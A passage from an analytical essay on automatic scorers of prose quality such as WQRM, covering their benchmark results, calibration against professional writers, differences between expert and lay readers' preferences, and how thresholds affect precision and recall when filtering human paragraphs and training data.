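Other models did just as well on this part. The reasoning model o1 got 68.7% and o3 got 67.5%, while GPT-4o rose from 47.7% to 67.3% with five worked examples in its prompt. Skywork did worse, choosing the student's paragraph in about two-thirds of the pairs, and the best Llama-based version of WQRM chose it in more than half. Some of the published originals may have been in the training data for o1, o3 and GPT-4o, which would give them an unfair advantage. However, o1 preferred the original in only 25.8% of the Synthetic Mirror pairs, where it would have had the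 same advantage.

The assumed labels make all these figures harder to interpret. The students were good writers, and a few of their paragraphs may be better than the originals. A scorer that correctly rated one of those higher would lose a point for it. The paragraphs are also much more alike in quality than those in an ordinary collection of human text, which includes dull and careless prose as well as good prose. Filtering such a collection might be easier, but the benchmark doesn't test it.

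It also does not test comparisons between texts on different subjects, because both texts in a pair respond to the same instruction. A filter has to make such comparisons.

### Later models on the LM Arena votes

WQRM scored 51.0% on LM Arena, which is indistinguishable from guessing because the margin of error is 2.2 points. The highest score in the original study was o3's 59.6%. Later researchers' models have done somewhat better on this part of the benchmark.

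*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 65.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 64.3% for o3, and 63.0% for both GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In October 2026, Li and colleagues tested two models trained with their EnGRICH method on the same 1,959 pairs. The method rewards a model for choosing the preferred answer and for writing a critique that covers the points a human critic would raise. The training data had 60,000 pairs, including 12,000 with human critiques and 6,000 story pairs from *LitBench*. Training raised the larger model, based on Gemma 3 12B, from 59.6% to 65.2%, and the smaller one from 55.5% to 61.2%. Six publicly available reward models scored between 52.8% and 59.2%.

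Differences of a few points between these papers mean little, because the prompts or settings probably differed. For example, o3 got 59.6% in the original study and 64.3% in the later one, and Skywork got 55.8% and 57.4%.

It's unclear why even the best models reached only about 65%. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest that the crowd's votes are broader and noisier than expert judgments, which would limit how well any model could do. But popular votes on stories can be easier to predict. In tests by Wang and colleagues, GPT-5 scored 76% on the Reddit votes in *LitBench*, nearly as high as the best model trained for that task, but only 59% on the pairs from *Beyond Correctness*, which differ mostly in taste.

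Neither of the 2026 papers reports results for the other four parts of the WQ benchmark, so they don't show whether newer models would agree with expert readers more often than WQRM does.

### The trial with nine writers

Chakrabarty and colleagues tested how writers react to texts that the scorer itself has selected, which a benchmark of existing labels can't show. They had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 50 drafts each, in response to 90 instructions for literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing of products recommended by the review site Wirecutter. Models trained to edit prose then produced 20 edited versions of each draft, and WQRM scored them all.

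The researchers discarded any version that scored below its draft. Each set they then put together contained three texts: the draft, a randomly chosen edit from those that remained ("random edit"), and the highest-scoring edit ("best edit"). They recruited nine professional writers through the mailing lists of leading American MFA programs and paid them $100 for every ten sets. Three writers ranked each set by overall quality, which gave 300 rankings.

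| Version | Mean rank (1 is best) |
|---|---|
| Best edit | 1.58 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| First draft | 2.26 |

A text's rank is one more than the number of texts placed above it, so a mean rank of 1.58 means the best edit lost about 29% of its comparisons with the other two texts. If the writers had ranked the texts at random, it would have lost half.

In one example, the writers ranked three versions of a paragraph in the same order as their WQRM scores. The paragraph is a first-person account of a novelist showing a first book to their father. The draft, which scored 3.30, includes an embrace "that spoke volumes" and ends by comparing the father's belief to a compass. The random edit scored 4.43. It cut some of the explanation but kept the compass comparison. The best edit, which scored 6.84, removed the comparison and ended with the narrator still hearing the father's voice. It was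 about a third shorter than the draft.

By design, WQRM ranked the draft lowest, the random edit second and the best edit highest in every set. A writer who simply preferred edited text to raw drafts would therefore have agreed with WQRM on both comparisons involving the draft. The comparison between the two edits is a better test. On average, the writers ranked the best edit 0.51 places above the random edit, three times the gap between the random edit and the draft. So they seem to have responded to what the score had selected, and not just to the editing.

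The best edit had the best mean rank in all three types of writing and for both models that wrote the drafts. The preference for it was stronger in fiction than in non-fiction, and stronger for drafts by GPT-4o than for those by Llama. The researchers attribute the difference between fiction and non-fiction to the large share of fiction in the training data.

Other scorers have varied much more between genres. In *Beyond Correctness*, the general reward model RM-Mistral-7B chose the preferred text in 78% of the English pairs of scripts but only 45% of the role-playing pairs, though these groups appear to be small. The trial had only three broad types of writing, one of them product marketing, so WQRM could still have similar weaknesses in genres such as poetry or memoir.

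### What a gap in score means

The trial also tested WQRM's calibration, which here means whether a larger gap in score makes writers more likely to prefer the higher-scoring text. Chakrabarty and colleagues compared the scores of every pair of texts within a set with the writers' preferences:

| Gap between the two scores | Agreement with the writers |
|---|---|
| 0.5 points or less | about 55% |
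| Any gap | 66% |
| More than 1 point | 72.2% |
| More than 3 points | about 80% |

The first and last rows are for individual writers. Agreement with the majority of the three writers rose more steeply with the gap, which suggests that some of the disagreement came from individual taste. The paper doesn't report how often the writers agreed with each other, so it's hard to tell how close 66% is to the best any scorer could do. But 66% is clearly better than chance, because the margin of error would be about 9 points even if each of the trial's 100 sets provided only one independent comparison.

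If one version of a paragraph scores 7.1 and another scores 6.8, a professional writer would probably prefer the higher-scoring version only 55% of the time, so the two are tied for most purposes. If the second version scored 4.0 instead, the writer would prefer the first about 80% of the time.

WQRM is therefore calibrated in the sense that agreement rises with the gap, but its points don't translate directly into probabilities. In the Bradley–Terry formula, a difference of 3 gives the higher-scoring text a 95% chance of winning. The observed figure of 80% corresponds to a difference of only about 1.4:

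ln(0.80 / 0.20) = 1.39

Anyone who used the formula with raw WQRM scores would be far too confident about large gaps.

Every comparison in the trial was between original or edited versions of the same machine draft, so none involved human-written paragraphs. The results support using WQRM to choose among a model's revisions, but they don't show that a writer would prefer the higher-scoring of two human-written paragraphs 80% of the time when the scores differ by more than 3 points. The Style Mimic results give some reason to expect lower agreement, although the paper doesn't break them down by the size of the gap.

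### One edit at a time

Chakrabarty and colleagues also checked whether the score responds to small changes. They took the edited paragraphs in LAMP's test set, undid all the editors' changes, and put them back one by one, scoring the paragraph after each step. The median score rose by about 0.2 with each edit. WQRM's training data didn't include these partly edited versions.

With about eight edits per paragraph, steps of 0.2 would add up to about 1.6 points. In the trial, writers agreed with the scorer 72.2% of the time when the gap was more than 1 point, so a full round of editing usually makes a difference that writers notice. A single edit usually doesn't, because a gap of 0.2 is well inside the range where they agreed with the scorer only 55% of the time. The score can show that a paragraph is getting better over several edits, but it's a poor basis for deciding whether to keep a single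 change.

The test also had no control edits, such as replacing a phrase with an equally good one to check that the score stayed level, or making the prose slightly worse to check that the score fell. Without these controls, the steady rise in scores might partly reflect the gradual removal of typical machine phrasing.

Evidence from ordinary text is weaker. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (2025) compared WQRM's scores with the number of faults that annotators had marked in two sets of texts. Texts with more faults tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.48 for news articles and only −0.19 for MS MARCO, a collection built around web search questions. The scores therefore account for about 23% of the variation in fault counts for news and 4% for MS MARCO. A count of faults isn't the same as quality, so a perfect match would be surprising. But most of the texts scored between 5.5 and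 7.5, so many pairs would be too close for the score to separate reliably.

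## Whose judgement the scorer learns

WQRM learned from writers with graduate training in creative writing, and most of the experts in its tests had a similar background. Other readers may want something else from a paragraph. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) showed the same pairs of excerpts to trained writers and ordinary readers, and the two groups tended to have opposite preferences.

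### The same excerpts, two groups of readers

In the study, 28 writers from leading American MFA programs and three language models imitated 50 acclaimed authors, among them Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Marilynne Robinson. The writers earned $75 per excerpt. The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old. Both groups received the same 20 samples of the author's work, description of the style, and outline of what should happen in the excerpt. Excerpts could be up to 450 words long. This produced 150 pairs, each with one human and one machine excerpt.

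The 28 writers then acted as the expert readers, though none judged their own work. The general readers were 516 college graduates recruited in the US and UK through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Three experts and 19 general readers compared each pair without knowing who had written what.

The researchers report the results as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so an excerpt that wins 80% of its comparisons has odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The odds ratio here is the machine excerpt's odds of winning divided by the human excerpt's odds, so a ratio of 1 means no preference and a ratio below 1 means a preference for the human writers.

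For writing quality, the odds ratio was 0.13 among experts and 1.82 among general readers. It's easy to read too much into the 0.13, which looks like a nearly eightfold preference for the human excerpts. Each pair has only one winner, so anything that lowers the machine's odds also raises the human's, and the ratio counts the preference twice. If the machine wins a share p of the comparisons, then

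odds ratio = [p / (1 − p)] ÷ [(1 − p) / p] = [p / (1 − p)]²

Solving for p shows that experts chose the machine's excerpt over the human one about 27% of the time, and general readers about 57% of the time.

In a second part of the study, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means that they trained it further on a chosen set of texts. They made 30 versions, each trained on the complete works of one living author. Both groups now preferred the machine's excerpts:

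| Comparison | Experts: odds ratio | Experts: machine chosen | General readers: odds ratio | General readers: machine chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality, prompted models | 0.13 | 27% | 1.82 | 57% |
| Style, prompted models | 0.16 | 29% | 1.06 | 51% |
| Quality, fine-tuned models | 1.87 | 58% | 5.42 | 70% |
| Style, fine-tuned models | 8.16 | 74% | 16.65 | 80% |

The percentages for prompted models come from the formula above, and those for fine-tuned models are the researchers' own estimates. "Style" here means how closely an excerpt captured the original author's voice.

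The experts seem to have disliked the prompted excerpts in large part because of recognisable machine habits. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of those excerpts as machine-written, but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted excerpts, experts chose those with higher Pangram scores less often, while general readers hardly penalised them. Cliché density accounted for about 16% of the link between Pangram's score and the experts' choices, leaving most of it unexplained.

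Loyalty to colleagues can't explain much of the experts' preferences. They were judging work by people from their own programs and may have favored a familiar way of writing, but they preferred the fine-tuned model's writing to their colleagues'.

### How much agreement there is to learn

Experts also agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of the prompted excerpts, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. Given how often each group chose the machine's excerpt, this means that two experts picked the same excerpt in roughly 77% of pairs and two general readers in roughly 55%.

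Low agreement puts a ceiling on any scorer, because a scorer gives the same answer whoever is reading. Suppose that a share q of readers would choose the machine's excerpt in a certain pair. Two of them will agree with probability

q² + (1 − q)²

and a scorer can do no better than name the majority's choice. If every pair divided readers equally sharply, agreement of 55% would mean a split of about 66 to 34, and agreement of 77% a split of about 87 to 13. Even a perfect scorer would therefore predict a single general reader's choice at most about 66% of the time, against 87% for a single expert. If some pairs divided readers more than others, both ceilings would be lower.

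The general readers leaned slightly but clearly toward the machine, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.53 to 2.15 for the odds ratio, so their preferences weren't just noise. Many readers' combined verdict is also steadier than any one person's, which is why a scorer trained on many votes can still learn something.

Some evidence suggests that trained and untrained readers respond to different features of a text. In *The Reader is the Metric*, Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025) analysed 101 readers' judgments of 1,471 stories from five earlier collections. For each reader, they trained a small model to predict that person's preferences from 17 measurable features, then sorted the readers into two groups by which features mattered most. The group made up mainly of lay readers gave more weight to complex sentences, varied vocabulary and readability, while the group made up mainly of critics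 and professional writers gave more weight to variety of themes, sentence rhythm and changes in emotional tone. Literature students fell into both groups.

In the same data, machine texts won 57.6% of comparisons judged by business students, but only 13.1% and 2.2% in two collections judged by critics and other experts. These figures exaggerate the difference between readers because the texts differed too. The students compared a small model's film synopses with those of average writers, while the experts compared language models with the novelist Patricio Pron or with stories from *The New Yorker*. No collection included both lay readers and critics, so even the two groups may partly reflect what people were given to read. The study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon is more convincing because both kinds of reader saw the same pairs.

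### Scorers built on other judgments

What a scorer's accuracy means depends on who supplied the labels, and several recent collections use judges very unlike the editors behind WQRM:

| Collection | Who judged | What they judged | Chance accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAMP, used for WQRM | MFA-trained writers | A machine draft and its edited version | 50% |
| *LitBench* | Reddit voters | Two human stories on the same prompt | 50% |
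| WritingPreferenceBench, from *Beyond Correctness* | 11 trained annotators | Two machine texts on the same prompt | 50% |
| StoryRMB, from *StoryAlign* | Language models, then students of English | Four stories, at most one of them human | 25% |

The stories in *LitBench* come from a Reddit forum where users post stories in response to prompts and vote on them. A story posted early has more time to collect votes, so *LitBench* included a pair only if the story with more votes was posted later. It excluded stories with fewer than 10 votes and pairs whose votes differed by less than 25%. The longer story had more votes in 65% of the remaining pairs, so *LitBench* removed pairs until length favored neither story. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

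The best trained scorer's 78% on this test is therefore how often it picked the story with more votes. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge, scored 73%, and six public reward models tested by Li and colleagues scored between 57% and 70%. One story can get more votes than another without anyone having compared the two. Raychev and colleagues stress that the votes only imply a preference, and *LitBench* acknowledges that votes also depend on humor, timing and an author's reputation.

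The researchers read 50 pairs of stories and often found a twist or a clever punchline in the one voters preferred. One prompt asked for a twist ending in 50 words or fewer, and in the winning story a singer bows to thunderous applause, then opens the microphone and pours out shampoo. The researchers also built a simple model to predict votes from recognisable features of the texts. In that model, detailed inner thoughts and emotional self-reflection counted in a story's favor, whereas many of the edits by LAMP's editors cut explanations of what characters felt. This only suggests that voters and editors differ in taste, since the model predicted just 61% of the votes and a character's reflections needn't be redundant.

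The votes may not even represent ordinary readers very well. In a further test, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and 46 crowd workers compared the stories that the vote-trained scorer ranked best and worst. They chose the top-ranked story only 56.4% of the time, which is poor given that the two stories were ranked first and last out of 64.

Later users of the data don't always keep track of who the judges were. *UniCreative* (2026) describes the *LitBench* preferences as "expert-annotated". *Unlearning Sycophancy Improves Machine Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a scorer trained on them to compare models' creative ability, although the scorer's prompt is about what Reddit users typically upvote. A higher win rate in that comparison means a model's stories are more like those that win votes on one forum.

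WritingPreferenceBench contains 1,800 pairs of texts, two-thirds of them in English, covering 51 kinds of writing, from poems to product manuals. Annotators scored each text from 0, for incoherent or irrelevant text, to 3, for original work fit to publish. The typical English pair has one text scored 3 and one scored 2, which the guidelines describe as competent but predictable. Accuracy on this test therefore measures how well a scorer tells original writing from competent writing, as defined in the guidelines and judged by the annotators.

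The 81.8% that the study reports for reasoning reward models is one model's result in English. The same model got 73.3% on the Chinese pairs, and the three reasoning models averaged 67% in English and 62% in Chinese. Reasoning doesn't reliably help. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 got only 48.1% in English when prompted as a judge, and on *LitBench*, a reward model trained to write out its reasoning fell to 72%.

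The 52.7% average for standard reward models covers four models, including AceMath, which is designed to score mathematics. AceMath's English results also match another model's exactly in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error. Leaving out AceMath and the other model's doubtful English result raises the average to 54.9%, which is still close to chance.

The pairs are also less well matched for length than the researchers' description suggests. Among the English texts, the standard deviation of length was three times as large for winners as for losers, so an unusually long text was more likely to be a winner, and a model could gain some accuracy from length alone.

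The task is still hard for newer models. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested prompted judges on a sample of these pairs, and most scored between 51% and 64%. GPT-5.2 scored 52.7%, or 57.2% with a written rubric.

Each of the 1,133 test items in *StoryAlign* has one preferred story and three rejected ones, and a scorer must give the preferred story the highest score. Its results are therefore not comparable with accuracy on pairs. If a scorer won each of the three comparisons 78% of the time and the comparisons were independent, it would pick the right story in 0.78³ = 47% of items. In practice, the figure would probably be somewhat higher. The best existing model, GPT-4o, got 66.3%, and the paper's own model, StoryReward, got 75.0%.

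These labels depend less on human judgement than those in the other collections. For 394 items, four language models ranked the stories and students of English checked the ranking, keeping it if they couldn't decide. For another 230, where the models disagreed strongly, the students ranked the stories themselves. For the remaining 509, the researchers assumed that a human story from Reddit was the best of the four and asked the students to confirm it.

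WQRM got 24.0% on this test, which is no better than guessing. That's surprising, because a scorer that always put the human story first and guessed on the other items would have got 59%. WQRM had almost always preferred published *New Yorker* paragraphs to machine versions, but it clearly didn't do the same for Reddit stories. Perhaps amateur prose has too many of the faults that editors correct. Or perhaps a model trained on paragraphs can't handle whole stories of this kind.

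### Should experts or ordinary readers set the standard?

The case for experts rests largely on their agreement. If readers barely agree about which of two texts is better, a scorer can learn little from them beyond a slight average preference. *LitBench*, although it uses votes, cites classic work by the psychologist Teresa Amabile, who found that expert judges of creative work tend to agree closely. Experts can also point to the phrase that bothers them and explain why. Their taste also has consequences, since some of the writers in the study by Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon have gone on to become magazine editors or sign contracts with major publishers.

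But people trained in similar workshops would probably agree with one another even if the workshops had taught them only a fashion. Experts with other training may look for other things. For *Rewarding Creativity* (2026), screenwriters judged 500 pairs of stories on criteria such as coherence, consistent characters and dramatic impact, which have little to do with the wording of a single paragraph. The fine-tuning result only partly answers this objection. The MFA readers did prefer text that no workshop graduate had written, but that text imitated the kind of author that workshops admire.

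The case for learning from ordinary readers is that most prose is meant for them. If a filter is meant to find writing that people will enjoy, then their enjoyment is what matters, and an expert can at best predict it. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon regard their college-educated readers as broadly representative of people who buy books. They also cite a *New York Times* quiz in which 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the machine-written passages. Marco and colleagues doubt that a universal standard of good writing exists, and want evaluators to specify which readers their evaluations represent.

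Relying on these preferences is a problem because they come from brief encounters. A reader may like seeing rain compared to a heartbeat once, but will not like it in every third paragraph. Experts have usually read much more prose of the kind they judge, which may be why clichés bother them more. People who use a filter that keeps thousands of paragraphs are in much the same position. None of these studies tested whether general readers would keep their preferences after that much repetition.

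Until someone does, the experts' standard seems the better default for selecting prose in bulk. The argument is much weaker when the task is choosing one story for a general audience, because repetition matters less and the readers' own reactions are easy to collect.

### Two filters, two sets of paragraphs

A filter reproduces the preferences of the people whose judgements trained its scorer. *LitBench* tested its best vote-trained scorer on WQRM's benchmark, and it agreed with the MFA-trained writers on only 47.8% of the LAMP-test pairs, where guessing would give about 50% and WQRM had reached 73% to 76%. Training on votes had therefore taught the scorer nothing useful about the differences those writers cared about.

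Here are two invented paragraphs on the same subject:

> A. Leah had told herself it was only a dog. Now, holding the empty lead, she understood that she had never really been looking after him. All those years, he had been giving her a reason to come home.
>
> B. Leah paid the vet and put the lead in her coat pocket. At home she filled the bowl, looked at it, and tipped the food back into the bag.

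A scorer trained on Reddit votes would probably score A higher, because it has emotional reflection and a small reversal at the end. One trained on editors' corrections would probably score B higher, because A explains what the scene could have implied. These are guesses based on the training data. Many readers would clearly prefer one of the two, but they wouldn't all choose the same one.

Even a moderate difference in taste has a large effect on what a strict filter keeps. Suppose two filters each keep the top 100 of 1,000 paragraphs. If their scores were unrelated, both would keep about 10 of the same paragraphs. If their scores followed a bell curve and had a correlation of 0.5, the filters would share about 32, so each would discard roughly two-thirds of what the other kept.

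The disagreement may be smaller for human prose than for machine drafts. On Style Mimic, the part of WQRM's benchmark that compares two human paragraphs, the vote-trained scorer scored the award-winning author's paragraph higher in 66.8% of pairs, almost exactly as often as WQRM's combined version did. But two scorers with similar accuracy can still rank many pairs differently. If their mistakes were independent, these two would agree on only about 56% of pairs.

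## Selecting human paragraphs with a threshold

A quality filter's threshold determines how much good writing it discards along with the bad. In one documented case, *Frankentext* used WQRM to filter human prose. The study had language models build stories mostly from passages copied from books, so Pham and colleagues needed a large supply of well-written human paragraphs.

### A cut at 7.5

The paragraphs came from Books3, a collection of about 197,000 books. The researchers split the books at blank lines and kept English paragraphs of 20 to 512 tokens in which at least half the characters were letters or digits. They removed tables of contents, copyright notices and similar text. This left 156 million paragraphs, or about 790 per book.

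Next, they scored the paragraphs with WQRM-R, the purely scalar version, and kept those that scored at least 7.5. In a footnote, they explain that they chose this threshold after reading some of the paragraphs the filter was removing, because it got rid of "extremely bad snippets" and kept the good ones. The footnote doesn't mention how many paragraphs they read or which other thresholds they considered. The paper also doesn't report what share of the 156 million paragraphs passed, or any test of the filter, such as readers' ratings of kept and discarded paragraphs.

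Two details give a rough idea of what share of paragraphs passed the filter. The team set up a search index with a random sample of 5.12 million paragraphs, then added the rest. If the index contained only paragraphs that had passed the filter, more than 3% passed. Another experiment used only *The Count of Monte Cristo* and yielded 629 usable paragraphs. The paper doesn't say whether that count was taken before or after the quality filter, but after seems likelier, because the average book had 790 paragraphs before filtering and this novel is several times longer than most. If it had five times as many eligible paragraphs as the average book, the filter kept about 16% of them. That's a guess based on one nineteenth-century novel in translation, but it suggests that 7.5 is a strict threshold.

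Even so, some unsuitable text got through. One finished story, about someone whose girlfriend may be an alien, includes a doctor's remarks about writing a monthly column on skin-care ingredients, with a web address and a stray hyphen in the middle of a word. The language model apparently copied this from one of the kept paragraphs. The passage doesn't fit the story, but it is clear and grammatical and has none of the clichés that LAMP's editors cut, so a high score isn't surprising.

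Mistakes of this kind did the project little harm. Each story normally started from 1,500 paragraphs, and the language model could leave out any that didn't fit. A hundred stories needed 150,000 paragraphs, about 0.1% of the 156 million. The filter could have wrongly discarded nine-tenths of the good paragraphs and still left plenty. Someone choosing passages for an anthology, or assembling a fair sample of good prose, would have to be much more careful about what the filter discarded.

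### Paragraphs shorter than the training data

WQRM learned from paragraphs of 150 to 400 words, but the shortest paragraphs in this project had only 20 tokens. Here is an invented one of about that length:

> He put the letter in the fire and went down to the yard to see about the horses.

Most were longer than this, but not by much. The 1,500 paragraphs for a typical story totaled about 103,000 tokens, an average of 69 tokens, or roughly 50 words, each. So the average paragraph was about a third as long as the shortest ones in WQRM's training data. The benchmark Chakrabarty and colleagues used to test WQRM contains no texts this short either.

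A short paragraph gives a scorer little evidence. LAMP's editors made about eight changes per 200-word draft, or one every 25 words. If the faults they fixed were scattered at random, more than half of all 15-word extracts from those drafts would contain none, even though the drafts were mediocre. Without a test, it's hard to know whether a scorer would give such an extract a middling score for lack of evidence or a high one for lack of faults.

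Scores for short paragraphs are also likely to be less stable. If the scorer averages the vectors of all the tokens, one unusual token makes up 1/20 of the average in a 20-token paragraph, but only 1/300 in a 300-token one. This matters more with a strict threshold, because some paragraphs will pass it by luck.

Short paragraphs in a book also depend on their neighbors for context. A reader of the novel would know whose letter it was and why it had to burn. Splitting a book at every blank line often produces paragraphs that can't stand alone, unlike those used to write LAMP's questions. Joining neighboring paragraphs until they reach 150 words would help with all three problems, although the filter would then have to keep or discard each joined passage as a whole.

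### Where 7.5 falls on the scale

The threshold matches the label that Chakrabarty and colleagues gave to MFA students' published paragraphs, but Pham and colleagues don't give this as a reason for choosing it. It would be a weak reason, because nothing in either paper suggests that WQRM-R was trained on those paragraphs.

On the scale WQRM-R learned, 7.5 is high. The edited LAMP paragraph about the rain scored 7.0, and the best edit of the paragraph about the novelist's father scored 6.84. The filter would probably discard both, though WQRM-R might score them a little differently, because the first score is an editor's and the second comes from the combined version of the model.

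A threshold of 7.5 would also reject most of the more ordinary texts in *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text*, both news articles and search answers. WQRM's scores for them ran from about 5.0 to 8.5. Most were between 5.5 and 7.5, which the paper describes as medium to moderately high quality. Scores for the search answers varied less and were mostly between 5.5 and 7.0.

These scores include text by language models, which wrote all of the answers and many of the news articles. The answers also averaged only 55 words, and the researchers don't specify which version of WQRM they used. Human paragraphs from books may well score higher, so the share that passed in Pham and colleagues' project could be larger than these figures suggest.

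When most scores fall within a range of two points, small changes in the threshold have large effects. As a rough model, suppose that scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 6.5 and a standard deviation of 0.7, which puts about 85% of them between 5.5 and 7.5:

| Threshold | Share of texts kept |
|---|---|
| 6.0 | 76% |
| 6.5 | 50% |
| 7.0 | 24% |
| 7.5 | 8% |
| 8.0 | 2% |

Lowering the threshold from 7.5 to 7.0 triples the number of texts kept. But in the WQRM trial, a half-point difference in score barely predicted which text the writers would prefer. To readers, many of the paragraphs just below any threshold are as good as those just above it.

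A small difference between genres has the same effect. If travel writing averaged 7.0 and news 6.5, with the same spread, a threshold of 7.5 would keep 24% of the travel writing and 8% of the news. The travel writing might be better, but most of WQRM's training data was fiction, so the scorer might simply give higher scores to prose that reads like a story.

### Precision and recall

Precision is the share of kept paragraphs that are good, and recall is the share of good paragraphs that the filter keeps. Raising the threshold usually improves precision at the expense of recall. Here are three possible thresholds for an invented collection of 1,000 paragraphs, 200 of them good:

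| Threshold | Good ones kept | Others kept | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 800 | 20% | 100% |
| Lenient | 190 | 640 | 23% | 95% |
| Middle | 140 | 240 | 37% | 70% |
| Strict | 80 | 64 | 56% | 40% |

The lenient threshold loses only 10 of the 200 good paragraphs, but the result is hardly better than the original collection. The strict threshold produces a set that is more than half good, but loses 120 good paragraphs. It saves a lot of work for an editor who will read everything that passes, because finding each good paragraph takes 1.8 paragraphs of reading instead of 5. It's a bad choice if the aim is to find as many good paragraphs as possible.

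Precision also depends on how much good writing there was to begin with. The simplest way to see this is with odds:

odds after filtering = odds before filtering × (share of good ones kept / share of others kept)

For the strict threshold, the odds that a paragraph is good are 200 to 800, or 0.25, before filtering, and the filter multiplies them by 0.40 / 0.08 = 5. This gives odds of 1.25, or five good paragraphs for every four others, which is a precision of 56%. The same filter would have had a precision of 21% if only 50 of the 1,000 paragraphs had been good, and 83% if 500 had been. So a threshold that works well on the archive of a literary magazine may work badly on a mixed collection of books, even if the scorer is equally accurate on both.

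The invented scorer is also fairly accurate, since these figures imply that it would score a good paragraph above one of the others roughly 74% of the time. WQRM-R's accuracy on pairs of human paragraphs was 59.3%, although that test was harder because the writers were all skilled. If a scorer had that lower accuracy, and the scores of good paragraphs and others followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that let through 8% of the others would keep only 14% of the good ones. That would leave 28 good paragraphs among 92, a precision of about 30%.

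Pham and colleagues chose their threshold by reading discarded paragraphs. In the invented collection, the strict threshold discards 856 paragraphs, of which 120 are good. Someone who read 50 of the discarded paragraphs would find about 43 weak ones and seven good ones. That reader could not tell from this fairly reassuring sample that the filter had discarded most of the good paragraphs in the collection, or how many weak ones it had kept.

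A better check is to have readers who don't know the scores judge samples from both sides of the threshold. Suppose a filter keeps 100,000 of a million paragraphs, and readers find 110 good paragraphs in a sample of 200 kept ones and 16 in a sample of 200 discarded ones. Precision is about 55%, so the filter kept about 55,000 good paragraphs. But 8% of the discarded sample was also good, which means the filter discarded about 72,000 good paragraphs and recall is only about 43%. The 8% has a margin of error of nearly 4 points, so recall could be anywhere from about 34% to 59%. Reading more of the discarded paragraphs would narrow that range.

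### A fixed score or a top share

A filter can also keep a fixed share of paragraphs, such as the top 10%, whatever their scores. This rule will discard excellent paragraphs from a strong archive and keep poor ones from a weak one. With a fixed threshold, the share kept depends on the archive, so a threshold of 7.5 might keep nearly everything in one and almost nothing in another.

A fixed threshold makes sense only if a given score means the same thing in every collection, which isn't guaranteed. In *Toward Cross-Lingual Quality Classifiers for Multilingual Pretraining Data Selection*, Turki, Sabolčec and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise useful training text in four Nordic languages, then applied it to French web pages. Its scores could range from 0 to 1, but the top 10% started at 0.027, so a threshold of 0.5 would have discarded well over 90% of the pages.

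The classifier still ranked the pages sensibly, though the absolute level of its scores wasn't useful. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with those of a classifier trained on French. A language model trained on the French pages it selected had a slightly higher average accuracy on a set of benchmarks than one trained on the French classifier's selection. WQRM's scores for human prose could likewise be useful for ranking but not as absolute values.

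Turki and colleagues adjusted the share of text to keep by experiment, and found that this was one way to get better results in French. When they kept only 10% of their Arabic text, they had to repeat it ten times to have enough for training, and when they kept 20%, they had to repeat it five times.

They also tried making the classifier's task harder. Its examples of poor text were normally random web pages, many of them obvious junk. In a second version, they took the examples from the third quarter of an earlier classifier's ranking, so the text was fluent but not very useful. This improved results in French and Spanish. A prose scorer might also benefit from using competent but dull human paragraphs as its poor examples.

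For a mixed collection of prose, a sensible compromise is to keep the same top-scoring share of each genre. A single threshold would discard most of the news because its average score is half a point lower. Keeping equal shares assumes that every genre has about the same proportion of good writing, and a low minimum score can prevent the worst results when that assumption is wrong.

### Removing junk from training data

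Developers of language models filter text on a much larger scale, and they can test a filter by training models on what it keeps. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues, 2026) examines a common method, in which a classifier learns to distinguish a small set of trusted documents from ordinary web pages. The developers of GPT-3 and Llama used filters of this kind.

The method turns each document into a vector of 384 numbers. A simple statistical model then learns to predict from the vector whether the document comes from the trusted set or the web. This prediction, a number between 0 and 1, is the quality score, and the filter keeps the highest-scoring share of the web pages. The team tried five trusted sets, including a set of mathematical web pages and ARC-Easy, a test of school science questions. For each set, they trained small language models on different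 shares of a web collection with 32 trillion tokens and measured the models' accuracy on ARC-Easy.

Stricter filtering generally improved accuracy, except with the mathematical set. Accuracy there fell when the share of text kept became too small, probably because the remaining text was too specialised.

The team then measured how well each model predicted the text of the trusted documents. With four of the five sets, stricter filtering improved the predictions up to a point and then made them worse. With two of the sets, the strictest filtering gave worse predictions than no filtering. If the filter worked by finding web pages similar to the trusted documents, stricter filtering should have kept improving the predictions.

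The explanation lies in what the classifier learns. An ideal classifier's score depends on a ratio:

score = r / (1 + r), where r = (frequency among trusted documents) / (frequency on the web)

The filter scores text higher for being unlike ordinary web pages as well as for resembling the trusted set. In an invented example, pages of kind A make up 20 in a million trusted documents and 10 in a million web pages, so r is 2 and the score is 0.67. Pages of kind B make up 10 in a million trusted documents and 1 in a million web pages, so r is 10 and the score is 0.91. B is less typical of the trusted documents than A, but it scores higher because it is so rare on the web.

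This was useful because trusted sets contain some poor documents too. Nait Saada and colleagues sorted the documents in one trusted set into ten groups by score. As filtering became stricter, the models got steadily better at predicting the top group and much worse at predicting the bottom one. Further training on the top group also improved a larger model's accuracy on ARC-Easy, while training on the same amount of text from the whole set did not.

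The team compared the filter with a method that samples web pages to match the trusted set as closely as possible. With a general set of trusted documents, that method produced models that predicted those documents better than the filter's models did but did worse on the science questions. It did better on the science questions only when they were the trusted set.

In another experiment, the filter selected the top 20% of the web collection. That selection then served as the new trusted set for a second round of filtering, which kept 1%. A model trained on the 1% had an accuracy of 53.8%, compared with 50.1% for one trained on the 20%. A developer with plenty of good text may therefore still gain from filtering it.

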